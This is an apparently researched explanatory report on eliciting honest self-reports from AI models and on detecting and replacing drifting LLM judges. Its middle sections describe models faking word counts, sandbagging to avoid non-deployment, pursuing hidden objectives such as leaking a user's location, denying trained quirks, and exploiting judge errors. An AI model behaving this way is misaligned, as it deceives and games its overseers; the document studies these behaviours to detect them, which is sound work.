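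Suppose a reporter answers 10,000 checkable questions and gets them all right. The usual statistics would put its error rate below about 0.03%, but only for questions of the same kind. The result rules out a reporter that guesses or is careless, but it does not help distinguish the translator from the simulator, because both would have answered every question correctly.

Mistakes in the labels make this problem worse. If people mislabel 1% of the training cases in a predictable way, the simulator can match all the labels, while the translator matches only 99%. Training, or a team that picks the reporter with the best score, will then favour the simulator.

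Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable, even if it is false. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally under all conditions will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a model that simulates the evaluator.

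The second result assumes that the training method does not favour some equally capable models over others. It shows that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. It does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings, or that favour honest models without guaranteeing honesty.

### Attempts to separate the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues test each proposed solution by looking for one conceivable case in which it would fail.

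One proposal is to get better labels by having a trusted person tamper with the vault and then label what really happened. This would catch a reporter that imitates an onlooker. But a reporter that considered every trick a human could think of would still pass, even though it would miss a trick based on physics that no human understands.

Another approach is to penalise complexity. The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only something like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. But if the predictor's concepts are strange enough, the dictionary could be larger than the model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computation, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

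The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. Many entrants suggested rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, since true information is useful. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that gives false answers but hides the useful information in its choice of words.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model on several levels of oversight quality, so that people using it can ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would give. To give that answer, the model must extrapolate beyond the evaluators available in training, and it might only learn to imitate a very well-informed human.

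ARC's standard is deliberately strict. A method that fails in one imagined case might work on every model built so far, so experiments on real models are still informative.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to report honestly. After a model has answered, a system message prompts it for a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate AI judge scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated keeps its reward for cheating and gets more for admitting it.

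In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. The model's confession stated that the answer had not met the requirement.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honesty to be the easier strategy when a model confesses. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so cheating earns more reward on average. If the model then has to confess, a denial might also fool the confession judge 50% of the time, but an honest confession can point to the line of code that does the cheating. If the judge accepts that evidence more than 50% of the time, honesty earns more reward than denial.

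OpenAI tested this by training a model on word-count tasks, with a weak judge grading both its answers and its confessions. As the model learned to fool the judge about its answers, its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. This is good evidence for the theory on tasks where anyone can check the answer by counting the words.

The argument is weaker for violations that are hard to detect. If the judge would accept a denial 99% of the time, confessing honestly is the better strategy only if the judge would accept the confession more than 99% of the time. A reader commenting on the post by Barak and colleagues makes a similar objection. In the commenter's scenario, a model does something wrong that a human would struggle to notice, and when asked about it, gives the answer a human would have given after looking at the easily measured signs.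 Checking a confession that "this is fine" is then as hard as checking the original work. The commenter still expects confessions to help while models are bad at predicting which lies will succeed.

Another commenter argues, more optimistically, that language models learn to imitate many characters from their training text, including honest ones, so training may only need to strengthen an existing honest character, and a few bad labels would do little harm. A third replies that the errors in the labels are biased rather than random. Imitating the human checker earns a reward whenever an honest answer would, and also when the checker is wrong. The outcome then depends on how strongly the model leans towards honesty at the start, which ARC's thought experiment cannot determine.

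### What the 4.4% counts

OpenAI reports that the average probability of a "false negative" was 4.4% across its tests, which were designed to provoke misbehaviour. It defines a false negative as a response in which the model fails to comply and then does not confess. The denominator is therefore all responses, including those with nothing to confess. A reader could easily take the figure to mean that the model hid 4.4% of its violations, but the hidden share depends on how often the model broke the rules:

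| Responses with a violation | Responses with an unconfessed violation | Share of violations not confessed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 4.4% | 44% |
| 25% | 4.4% | 18% |
| 50% | 4.4% | 9% |

By this measure, the screener in the worked example would score 0.2%, which looks very good, even though it misses 10% of the violations. A model could also lower its score by breaking fewer rules, without becoming more candid.

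The average can also hide large differences between tests. Five tests with rates of 22%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 0% would average 4.4%. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* reports that in some of the hacking tests, the model confessed in nearly 90% of the cases where it broke the rules. That figure does use violations as its denominator, and it is the one to ask for in every category.

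Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report failing an objective and less likely to report only uncertainty. This improvement is useful, but it could come from more thorough self-examination as well as from greater honesty.

Most of the tests showed this improvement, but results on the test for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, seemed to get worse. In that test, the model learned that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of the apparent failures, which were borderline cases, its confession admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay under the limit. Unlike the answers, that motive can't be checked against a key.

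### When the model does not know it erred

OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. This finding is less certain than the count of missed confessions because it depends on a judgement about what the model knew.

If OpenAI is right, confessions will work best on deliberate cheating and worst on honest mistakes. A company whose agents mostly fail by misreading files should expect a lower confession rate than one whose agents mostly exploit weak tests. The first company would still need to check each claim against the work record to find errors its agents haven't detected.

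Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer questions honestly but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. The fixed format of a confession makes this more likely.

### From admitting mistakes to revealing secrets

In *Spilling the Beans* (ICLR, 2026), Li, Phuong and Tan tested whether honesty about small matters carries over to large ones. They wrote 385 high-school-level factual questions and used each twice, for 770 training examples. The model answered wrongly in half of the examples, and in all of them it then truthfully told the user whether its answer had been correct. They call this method self-report fine-tuning.

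They then gave the trained model, a version of GPT-4.1, four long tasks. For each task, they ran the model 20 times with a hidden objective and 20 times without one, and questioned it after each run. In one task, the hidden objective was to share the user's location with an outside email address while planning a day trip. The instructions told the model to keep the objective confidential.

The ordinary GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective, so its F1 score was 0. The trained model scored 0.98, and it falsely admitted to a hidden objective in at most 1% of the runs in which it had none. Depending on the task, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, while the ordinary model revealed none. When the researchers gave it an innocent cover story, it revealed as much as before on three of the four tasks. The training did not make it less likely to pursue the hidden objective.

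In a follow-up experiment that bears on the vault problem, Li and colleagues chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, presumably because it believed its wrong answers. Training it to call those answers false, which was correct, mostly eliminated the effect on hidden objectives. Training it to call them true, which matched its apparent belief, restored much of the effect. So the trainer has to know what a model believes in order to teach it to report its beliefs. The truth is a good guide to those beliefs on easy questions, but it may not be on the questions where people most need the model's help.

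Two things limit the result. First, the trained model also became less obedient. When the developer's instructions conflicted with a user's request, it followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%. The order to keep the secret was one of the developer's instructions, so some of the confessions may reflect disobedience more than honesty, though Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause. Second, the hidden objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat text it could still read in order to confess. An objective acquired through training might be much harder for the model to put into words.

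### Testing on models with known secrets

Testers can validate self-reports about hidden facts on models whose hidden facts they already know, as researchers do with auditing agents. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) did this with a secret learned in training, using an open copy of a model that Anthropic had designed for auditing exercises. The copy's developers had trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow invented quirks, such as adding country populations where they were irrelevant, and to deny doing so.

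Dietz and colleagues gave the model a small set of extra weights that stay switched off while it answers. Afterwards, the software switches them on and prompts the model for an honest review. None of the training examples for these weights contained the invented quirks.

| Reviewer | Affected responses caught | Clean responses cleared |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model itself, without the extra weights | 0.0% | 100.0% |
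| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the extra weights | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The gap between the last two rows suggests that the model revealed something an outsider could not see. But the outside reviewer, unlike the model, had no training in reviewing, which may explain some of the gap. The written reviews are stronger evidence because many of them named the quirks, which the developers had invented and an ordinary model had no information about.

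Half of the test responses were affected. If only 2% had been affected, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 30%. Dietz and colleagues also trained each version only once and reported the best result from two to four ways of asking for the review.

The versions that reviewed the model's original internal states were only 85% to 87% accurate overall. The best versions had the extra weights on while they reread the response, which changed those states slightly. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what information the model contained in general than of why it wrote a particular response.

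Like planted faults, planted secrets may be unusually easy to find, because their designers can describe them in words. But what a predictor has learned about an unfamiliar way to fool a camera might not correspond to any human concept.

### Comparing methods and checking predictions later

A self-report is more believable if a method with different weaknesses gives the same answer. One such method could be reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Barak and colleagues tested whether an AI monitor did better with the chain of thought, the model's self-report (which they call a confession), or both. The monitor often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, but confessions sometimes improved its performance. Many of the tests were about whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which confessions were not designed to reveal.

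Agreement between these two sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because both come from the same model. If the model hasn't detected its mistake, the mistake won't appear in its reasoning or its confession. Tools that read a model's internal states are more independent, but they can have the vault problem too. A model that is good at predicting human judgements has to represent those judgements internally, and a tool might read them instead of the model's own beliefs.

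People can also record a model's answer now and check it when better evidence becomes available. Christiano and colleagues imagine a thief who hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips. A reporter that had said "safe" would then be proved wrong. But a simulator that could predict the rip would say "stolen" from the start, because people would eventually find out. It would give false answers only about thefts that people never discover, so it would pass every delayed check. Delayed checks are therefore most useful when the reporter can't predict which of its answers people will later be able to verify.

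A team can turn the question of whether a model would act differently unobserved into a prediction of this kind. The team asks the model how it would behave, then runs it many times in settings where it has no apparent reason to think anyone is watching. If the model predicted no difference but deletes its logs in 3 of 100 such runs, the prediction was wrong, whether from dishonesty or poor self-knowledge. If it behaves well in all 100, the result supports the prediction only to the extent that the model believed it was unobserved. The team has to record the runs to score them, and the model may have guessed that it was being recorded.

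## Noticing that a judge has changed, and replacing one safely

Suppose the judge in the worked example flags 6.7% of transcripts one month and 5.8% the next. If the judge hasn't changed, the violation rate has fallen from 2% to about 1%. But if the judge's specificity has risen from 0.95 to 0.96, the agents may be breaking the rules as often as before. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't help here, because a team that still uses the old error rates will get a corrected rate of about 0.9% in both cases.

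Researchers use the word "drift" for both changes in the judge and changes in the agents it evaluates. A team that confuses the two may withdraw a good release when only the judge has changed, or leave a real fault in the agents because it blames the judge.

### Judges that change without notice

A team may not know when a supplier has altered the model behind its judge. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often this happens. They sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words. They found 36 likely changes at six of the ten providers, a little over one per model per year of tracking.

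The check costs about 14 cents a year per model, and in laboratory tests it could detect a single step of extra training. But only 23% of the hosted models the researchers could reach through one large gateway return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the model's ordinary output. The method searches for inputs on which even a tiny change in the model alters the answer, then keeps sending them to the model.

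Either check can show a team that something has changed, but not whether the verdicts have. New hardware or software at the supplier can also set off the first check. To find out whether the verdicts have changed, the team has to give the judge cases with known answers.

### Anchor sets

An anchor set is a collection of fixed cases, with frozen reference labels, that the current judge scores repeatedly. The company might set aside 100 transcripts with violations and 100 without, and use them for nothing else. These transcripts and their labels stay the same when the company updates its agents, so if the judge flagged 90 of the 100 violations in January and flags 70 in June, the judge has changed. The cause may be the model, its instructions, its settings, or the software that reads its output.

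Some change in a judge's verdicts is noise, because many judges do not always give the same verdict on the same item. An ordinary significance test can allow for this if a team checks its anchors twice a year, but not if it checks them continuously, because every check is another chance of a false alarm. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate, 20 independent runs will produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

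In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated streams of 1,200 scored items in which nothing changed, re-scoring one anchor after every five items. A test on a rolling window of recent anchor scores, repeated at every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams on one dataset and 67% on another. Li calls this test the industry default but gives no evidence of how common it is.

### Evidence as a bet

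Li's alternative is an anytime-valid test, meaning its false-alarm guarantee holds however often someone checks the result. The test works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and can win a lot only if the judge has changed.

The human labels and the judge's scores both run from 0 to 1. For each anchor, the software converts the difference between them into a gap, g, that also runs from 0 to 1:

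g = (judge's score − human label + 1) ÷ 2

Before monitoring starts, the original judge scores every anchor, and the average gap becomes the baseline, q₀. If the original judge scores 0.10 above people on average, q₀ is 0.55. A bet that the judge has become harsher then multiplies the stake after each anchor by

1 + λ × (q₀ − g)

where λ is the size of the bet. A second bet, that the judge has become more lenient, uses (g − q₀) instead. (Li's text describes the two directions the wrong way round, but the formulas are right.)

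Here are four steps of the first bet, with invented scores and λ fixed at 2 for simplicity:

| Anchor | Judge's score | Human label | Gap g | Multiplier | Stake afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.450 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.575 | 0.95 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.400 | 1.30 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.500 | 1.10 | 1.63 |

In the real procedure, the software chooses λ from the earlier gaps, so it bets more when they have been consistently on one side of the baseline. It must choose λ before the next score arrives. It also caps λ, here at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.55) = 2.22, so that the stake can never become negative.

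If the judge hasn't changed, g averages 0.55 and the multiplier averages 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average, whatever the size of the bets. The chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100, by Ville's inequality. Li's judge scores five qualities, and the software bets in both directions on each, so there are ten stakes. If the software raises an alarm when any stake reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 10%. In general, the threshold is 2R ÷ α for R qualities and a tolerated false-alarm chance of α.

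If the judge starts giving scores 0.10 lower, g falls by 0.05 on average, and a bet of 2 multiplies the stake by about 1.10 with each anchor. Reaching 100 takes at least 48 anchors, or about 240 items at Li's rate. It usually takes longer, because losses along the way slow the growth.

### Attributing a change to the system or the judge

The anchors run beside a main monitor that tracks the quality of new work. In Li's design, a cheap judge scores every item and a stronger one scores a sample, usually 30%. The monitor combines the two sets of scores using a form of prediction-powered inference and runs its own betting test for a fall in quality. But it will also report a fall if the strong judge becomes harsher.

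Li's rule for deciding between the two depends on a waiting period of W items:

- If neither alarm sounds, nothing has changed.
- If the anchor alarm sounds first, alone or no more than W items after the main alarm, the judge has changed.
- If the main alarm sounds and W items pass without an anchor alarm, the system has changed.

With W = 300, the team waits 300 items after a main alarm to see whether an anchor alarm follows. If the main alarm goes off at item 600 and the anchor alarm at item 800, the team concludes that the judge has changed. If there is still no anchor alarm at item 900, the team attributes the main alarm to a change in the system. A larger W delays that second conclusion but allows more time to detect a changed judge from the anchors.

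Li tested the rule on two sets of human-rated text, chatbot answers (HelpSteer2) and summaries (TL;DR), with the change at item 300 and 60 runs per condition. In the first test, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. This was a switch to a lighter model as well as a newer version, but it was subtle, raising average scores by at most 0.07. How often the anchors caught it depended heavily on how many there were and how often the judge re-scored them:

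| Anchors | Frequency | Detected, chatbot answers | Detected, summaries |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 50 | Every 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | Every 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | Every 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The figure of 60 out of 60 slightly overstates the detection rate. Li's comparison with other tests gives a rate of 97% for the same setting, apparently because two of the alarms came before the change. Detection was also slow, with a median delay of 498 items. The rule never attributed the change to the system in this test, but it was very unlikely to, because the main monitor raises an alarm only when scores fall and the new judge was more lenient.

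The second test was harder. Li kept the model but told it to score strictly, which lowered average scores on four of the five qualities of the chatbot answers by 0.04 to 0.15. This did trigger the main monitor. With W = 300, the rule named the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly named the system in the other 10. With W = 50, it was wrong in 29. On the summaries, where the strict instructions lowered scores more, it was right in all 120 runs. (Li's abstract gives 240, but the table of results has 120.)

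In half of those 120 runs the system had also become worse, and Li counts "judge" as the right answer there too. That is defensible, since nobody can trust the main monitor until the problem with the judge is resolved. But a team that takes "judge" to mean the product is fine would have missed a real decline in 53 of the 60 runs on chatbot answers. After a "judge" verdict, the team still has to re-examine recent work with a judge it trusts.

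A small anchor set can be slow to detect a change in the judge and, worse, can lead the rule to attribute that change to the system being evaluated. In a test with only 50 anchors, re-scored every 20 items, and a large artificial drop in the judge's scores, the main monitor raised an alarm long before the anchors did. As a result, the rule attributed 48 of 60 changes to the system, although all 60 came entirely from the judge. Li therefore recommends choosing the main monitor first, then using enough anchors to detect a change in the judge before that monitor does.

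The anchor test raised false alarms in 2 of 60 unchanged streams. A traditional method that Li tuned on 60 extra streams also had few false alarms, but it caught the lenient judge on chatbot answers only 8% of the time. The recommended setup costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything, and the anchors account for roughly a third of that cost.

### What steady anchors can hide

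Li's test tracks the average gap. If a new judge is harsher on half the anchors and equally more lenient on the rest, the average stays the same and the test doesn't detect the change. For a screener, missing more violations and raising more false alarms could cancel out in the same way. Running separate bets on the anchors with violations and those without is safer, though it divides the evidence. A change that affects only one topic, such as transcripts with a lot of code, will also take longer to detect in a set that covers all topics.

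The labels can become outdated. If the company decides that agents may now delete temporary files, an anchor that people labelled a violation is no longer one. The team then has to relabel the set and calculate a new baseline.

A judge can also become less accurate without changing, because the answers it judges change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three small models, each with three methods, to pick the correct one of two answers. The training answers came from older, weaker models. On mathematics problems, all nine judges did worse on answers from newer, stronger models than on answers from the older ones.

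Some of that decline may be because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. But retraining the judges on the newer answers improved their accuracy on those answers in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points, so outdated training was part of the problem. The retrained judges were about as accurate on the old answers as before, and sometimes more accurate. These judges were specially trained, so the effect may differ in size for a general model following written instructions.

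Anchors from last year's agents would not have revealed this decline, since the judges would have scored them just as before. A team therefore needs a fixed set of anchors to detect changes in the judge, and a second set to check that the judge still works on the team's current agents. It should regularly add newly labelled outputs from those agents to the second set. The judge should not be trained on either set. Singh and colleagues found that nearly all their judges did better on questions they had trained on, even when the answers were new, so anchors that leak into training would make a judge look better than it is.

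### Newer judges are not reliably better

Many changes of judge are planned, usually because a supplier has released a newer model. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested whether switching to a newer model while keeping the same instructions improves verdicts. They had 23 versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models score from 0 to 3 how well a passage answered a search query, then compared those scores with human ones. Newer versions were sometimes better and sometimes much worse.

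When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini under a simple set of instructions, exact agreement with people fell from 56% to 36% on one year's data and from 60% to 39% on another's. Yu and colleagues report that the new model got 28% of its predecessor's correct verdicts wrong, but their accuracy figures imply that 28% of all cases went from right to wrong, which is nearly half of the verdicts that had been correct. Under a more complex procedure that scored each passage against a list of questions, the same replacement raised agreement from 39% to 45% and from 50% to 51%. So the effect of an upgrade depends on the instructions as well as the model.

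An improved average can also hide new mistakes. Llama 3.1 was far more accurate than Llama 3 under the simple instructions, but 6.7% of all cases still went from right to wrong. Small updates can introduce few new mistakes. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of cases went from right to wrong.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also found little benefit from most upgrades. It made 18 comparisons across four datasets, each between neighbouring sizes of Qwen3 or neighbouring releases of MiniMax. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it found a significant improvement in only two, both between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up. When judging pairs of answers, the MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points, so the tests could have missed a small gain, but a large one is unlikely.

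### Three ways a new judge can differ

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) argue that the right response to a new judge depends on how its scores differ from the old judge's. They treat a score as the result of three steps. The judge assesses several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, then adds its weighted assessments to a fixed offset, and converts the total into a score.

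If only the judge's offset changes, every score shifts up or down by the same small amount and the cases keep their order, so a team can adjust the old scores to match the new ones.

A new judge that weights the criteria differently can rank the same proposals in a different order. Suppose proposal A has 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, while B has 5 and 8. An old judge that gives soundness 70% of the weight and novelty the rest scores A at 6.8 and B at 5.9. A new one that gives soundness 40% scores A at 5.6 and B at 6.8. Two proposals with the same old overall score may get different scores from the new judge, so no formula can reliably convert old scores to new ones, and the team has to score the old material again.

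If the last step flattens, the scores no longer distinguish good work from bad. The team should not use the new judge for that task, at least not with those instructions.

Zhang and Yang fixed their main analyses in advance and tested three upgrades of open-weight models on 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences. Anchors made up 48 of the proposals, with 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary submissions. Separation in the table below is the difference between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, in standard deviations. Kendall's tau measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the other proposals.

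| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average shift on anchors (standard deviations) | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Average shift on other proposals | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Separation, old and new | 1.88, 3.17 | 1.00, 3.92 | 0.73, 0.24 |
| Tau, old against new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Tau, old version run twice | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
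| Tau, new version run twice | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Zhang and Yang classify the Qwen case as mainly a shift, but rescaling still did little for individual proposals. The best method cut the average difference between the old and new scores only from 0.83 points to 0.81, so rescaling is mostly useful for correcting averages.

They classify the change from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 as a change of order. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, but stretching the scale would also produce that pattern. The low tau is better evidence, as is the fact that every rescaling method they tried made the old scores a worse match. The new order was also an improvement, since Gemma 4 agreed with human reviewers about which proposals were sound more closely than the other five models did, with a rank correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.29 to 0.35. A changed order is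 therefore a reason to rescore old work, but the new judge may still be worth keeping.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but its written explanations were still specific to each proposal. When it was asked to list defects instead, its lists separated clean anchors from flawed ones better than its predecessor's did. Anyone who checked the new judge by reading a few explanations would probably have approved it. Yu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in newer versions of Gemini Flash. Under the complex procedure, the final score contradicted sound written reasoning in about 18% of these versions' new errors, according to an AI classifier whose output the researchers spot-checked.

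The failure depended on the wording and the task. Rephrasing the instructions without changing their meaning restored part of the spread in Mistral's scores, but changing the temperature did not. On 48 pieces of code, Mistral 3.2 distinguished better code from worse almost as well as its predecessor, though it was much more lenient. A team that uses one judge for several tasks therefore needs anchors from each task.

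Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of extra facts about each proposal, but the gap between the versions' scores barely changed. Irrelevant facts in the same format had about as much effect.

### A test before deployment

Zhang and Yang propose a test that needs about 200 calls to the judges, enough for each version to score 48 anchors twice. It asks three questions in order:

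| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Do the scores still discriminate? | More than half of the new scores have the same value, or separation is below 0.30 | Do not deploy the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | Tau between versions is lower than tau between two runs of either version | Rescore old material, or keep the old judge |
| Has the scale shifted? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions | Rescale the old scores using the anchors |

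Answering the first question requires checking for both warning signs. Mistral's separation of 0.24 is so close to the limit that it triggered the warning only about half the time when the researchers resampled the anchors, but the repeated score was unmistakable.

After setting the limits, they tried the test on two pairs of models available through a supplier's service, all judging the same proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations and still separated clean from flawed anchors well. The two versions disagreed on 6 of 48 pass-or-fail decisions (12.5%), so the test's recommendation was to rescale. DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro was more lenient than V4 Flash by 0.42 standard deviations and separated the anchors slightly better. Those two disagreed on 8 of 48 decisions, and the recommendation was the same.

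The researchers then had both GPT versions score 220 more proposals. Scores shifted by 0.73 standard deviations, more than on the anchors, and the versions disagreed on 33% of decisions. Rescaling with the anchors, as recommended, reduced this to 19%. The researchers did not repeat this step with DeepSeek.

Neither of these trials included the second question. On the anchors, tau between the GPT versions was 0.85, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for two runs of the same version. Applied literally, the rule would have counted this as a changed order and called for rescoring, as it would have for Qwen, which Zhang and Yang treat as mainly a shift. The rule doesn't account for the size of the difference, so a team has to decide how much reordering it can tolerate. Even a small amount matters if the team publishes rankings, but it may be able to ignore much more if it only compares an average with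 a target.

Zhang and Yang also acknowledge that they chose the cut-offs by convention, after much of the data existed, and that three upgrades and two service pairs cannot show how judges usually change. About 24 anchors were enough for judges that worked normally, provided the set deliberately included both clean and flawed cases. With 8 anchors picked at random, 62% of the samples had too few clean or too few flawed cases to calculate separation. Zhang and Yang advise checking a larger sample of ordinary work when a result is close to a cut-off, such as 6 disagreements out of 48.

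They have not tried the test on a live switch to a different supplier's model, but comparisons across model families in their data suggest that such a switch is more disruptive than an upgrade. Changing families replaced 40% to 77% of the proposals in the top 30%, while upgrading within a family replaced 34% to 52%.

### Moving from the old judge to the new one

Even if a new judge passes the test, its results may not be comparable with earlier ones, so the team should keep the old judge available until the move is complete. The team can store the exact files of an open-weight model and the software that runs them, but it depends on the supplier to keep a hosted model available.

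Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity, will close on December 31, 2026, and its operators will not directly help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) describe the service as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically in several research fields. Nobody will be able to run it beside a new judge after it closes, so teams that need continuity have to score their anchors and a sample of recent material with it before then.

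While both judges are available, the team runs them side by side on ordinary work but keeps acting on the old one's verdicts. For yes-or-no verdicts, people need to label only the disagreements to learn which judge is better, because exactly one judge is right in each. Suppose the two disagree on 300 of 10,000 transcripts, and people who cannot see the verdicts find 20 violations in those 300. If the new judge flagged 15 of the violations and the old one flagged the other 5, the new judge catches 10 more violations overall. If the old judge wrongly flagged 200 of the remaining 280 transcripts and the new one 80, the new judge also raises 120 fewer false alarms. This comparison does not reveal violations that both judges missed, so the team still needs new estimates of sensitivity and specificity before it corrects any totals.

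The team must then decide what to do with past results. If only the scale has shifted, it can rescale them and state that it did so. If the new judge ranks items in a different order, the team should run it over the old material, which is possible only if the team kept the transcripts as well as the scores. If rescoring everything costs too much, rescoring a random sample from each past period is enough to redraw a trend, but correcting a ranking requires rescoring every item that could change places. The team should keep the original scores, because people made decisions based on them.

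Pozzobon and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, show why a team can't just copy old scores into a new comparison. The operators of Perspective, a toxicity-scoring API, often retrained it, and Hartmann and colleagues add that they did so without version numbers or disclosure. Researchers who compared a new model's score with one published earlier were therefore sometimes using scores from different versions of the judge. Yu and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that such updates can change which model ranks higher.

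A version log helps the team trace these problems. For every verdict, it should record the model and its exact version, the full instructions and scoring guide, the settings, and the raw output. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* adds to this list the share of outputs that the software failed to read and what it did with them. In the paper's own experiment with debating judges, accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 percentage points after some debates. But when the software could not read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and nobody had logged how often that happened. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

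### When a system trains against its judge

A judge can lose validity faster when developers use its scores to train a system or to choose between versions of it. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers, perhaps because it favours a confident tone. Training that rewards acceptance will favour whatever the accepted answers have in common, including the tone. The system's remaining mistakes will then tend to be the kind that the judge accepts, and the judge may wrongly accept well over 30% of them. Its scores on the anchors will stay the same, because the judge itself hasn't changed.

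Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, concludes from months of running such systems that optimisation finds the gap between what a judge measures and what its designers meant it to measure. How quickly this happens depends on how hard the system optimises. Zhang and Yang had an AI model revise 40 proposals over six rounds, using feedback from one fixed judge. When that judge scored the proposals afresh, their scores had risen by 0.30 standard deviations. According to scores from judges of another family, not used in the revisions, the feedback helped about as much as generic revision advice. The experiment rules out an extra gain from the feedback of 0.26 standard deviations or more, but it could have missed a smaller one. Training a model over thousands of steps also applies far more optimisation pressure than six rounds of editing.

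Error rates measured before training therefore become unreliable as the system adapts. To update them, people have to label new outputs from the trained system, including some that the judge scored highly, because those will contain the errors it rewards. It also helps to keep a second judge out of training. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the second judge's scores and the human labels do not, the system is probably learning to exploit the training judge's errors. The second judge works as a check only while nobody uses it to choose between versions of the system, because that would favor versions that exploit its errors too.

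## Reviewing a source whose past results are disputed

Disputes about a judge's past verdicts are harder to handle than a change in the judge that a team catches early, because people have already acted on the verdicts. Somebody has to find out how many were wrong, repair the damage and decide who judges in the meantime. Texas has faced these problems since it began using software to score school essays.

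### Automated essay scoring in Texas

Texas pupils take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) from third grade. A redesign in 2023 added many more questions that pupils answer in their own words. In December 2023 the Texas Education Agency began using an automated scoring engine for most of those answers.

Cambium Assessment, which developed the engine, explains in the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* that the engine measures features such as spelling, grammar and paragraphing, along with others related to meaning, and predicts the score a human reader would give. It is not a generative model like ChatGPT. For each question, it learns from about 3,000 answers that people have scored, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*.

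The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how the engine scores every answer written in English and then sends at least a quarter of them to people. Some are a random sample for monitoring the engine, and the rest are answers that are unusual or that the engine scored with low confidence. When a person scores an answer, that score is final.

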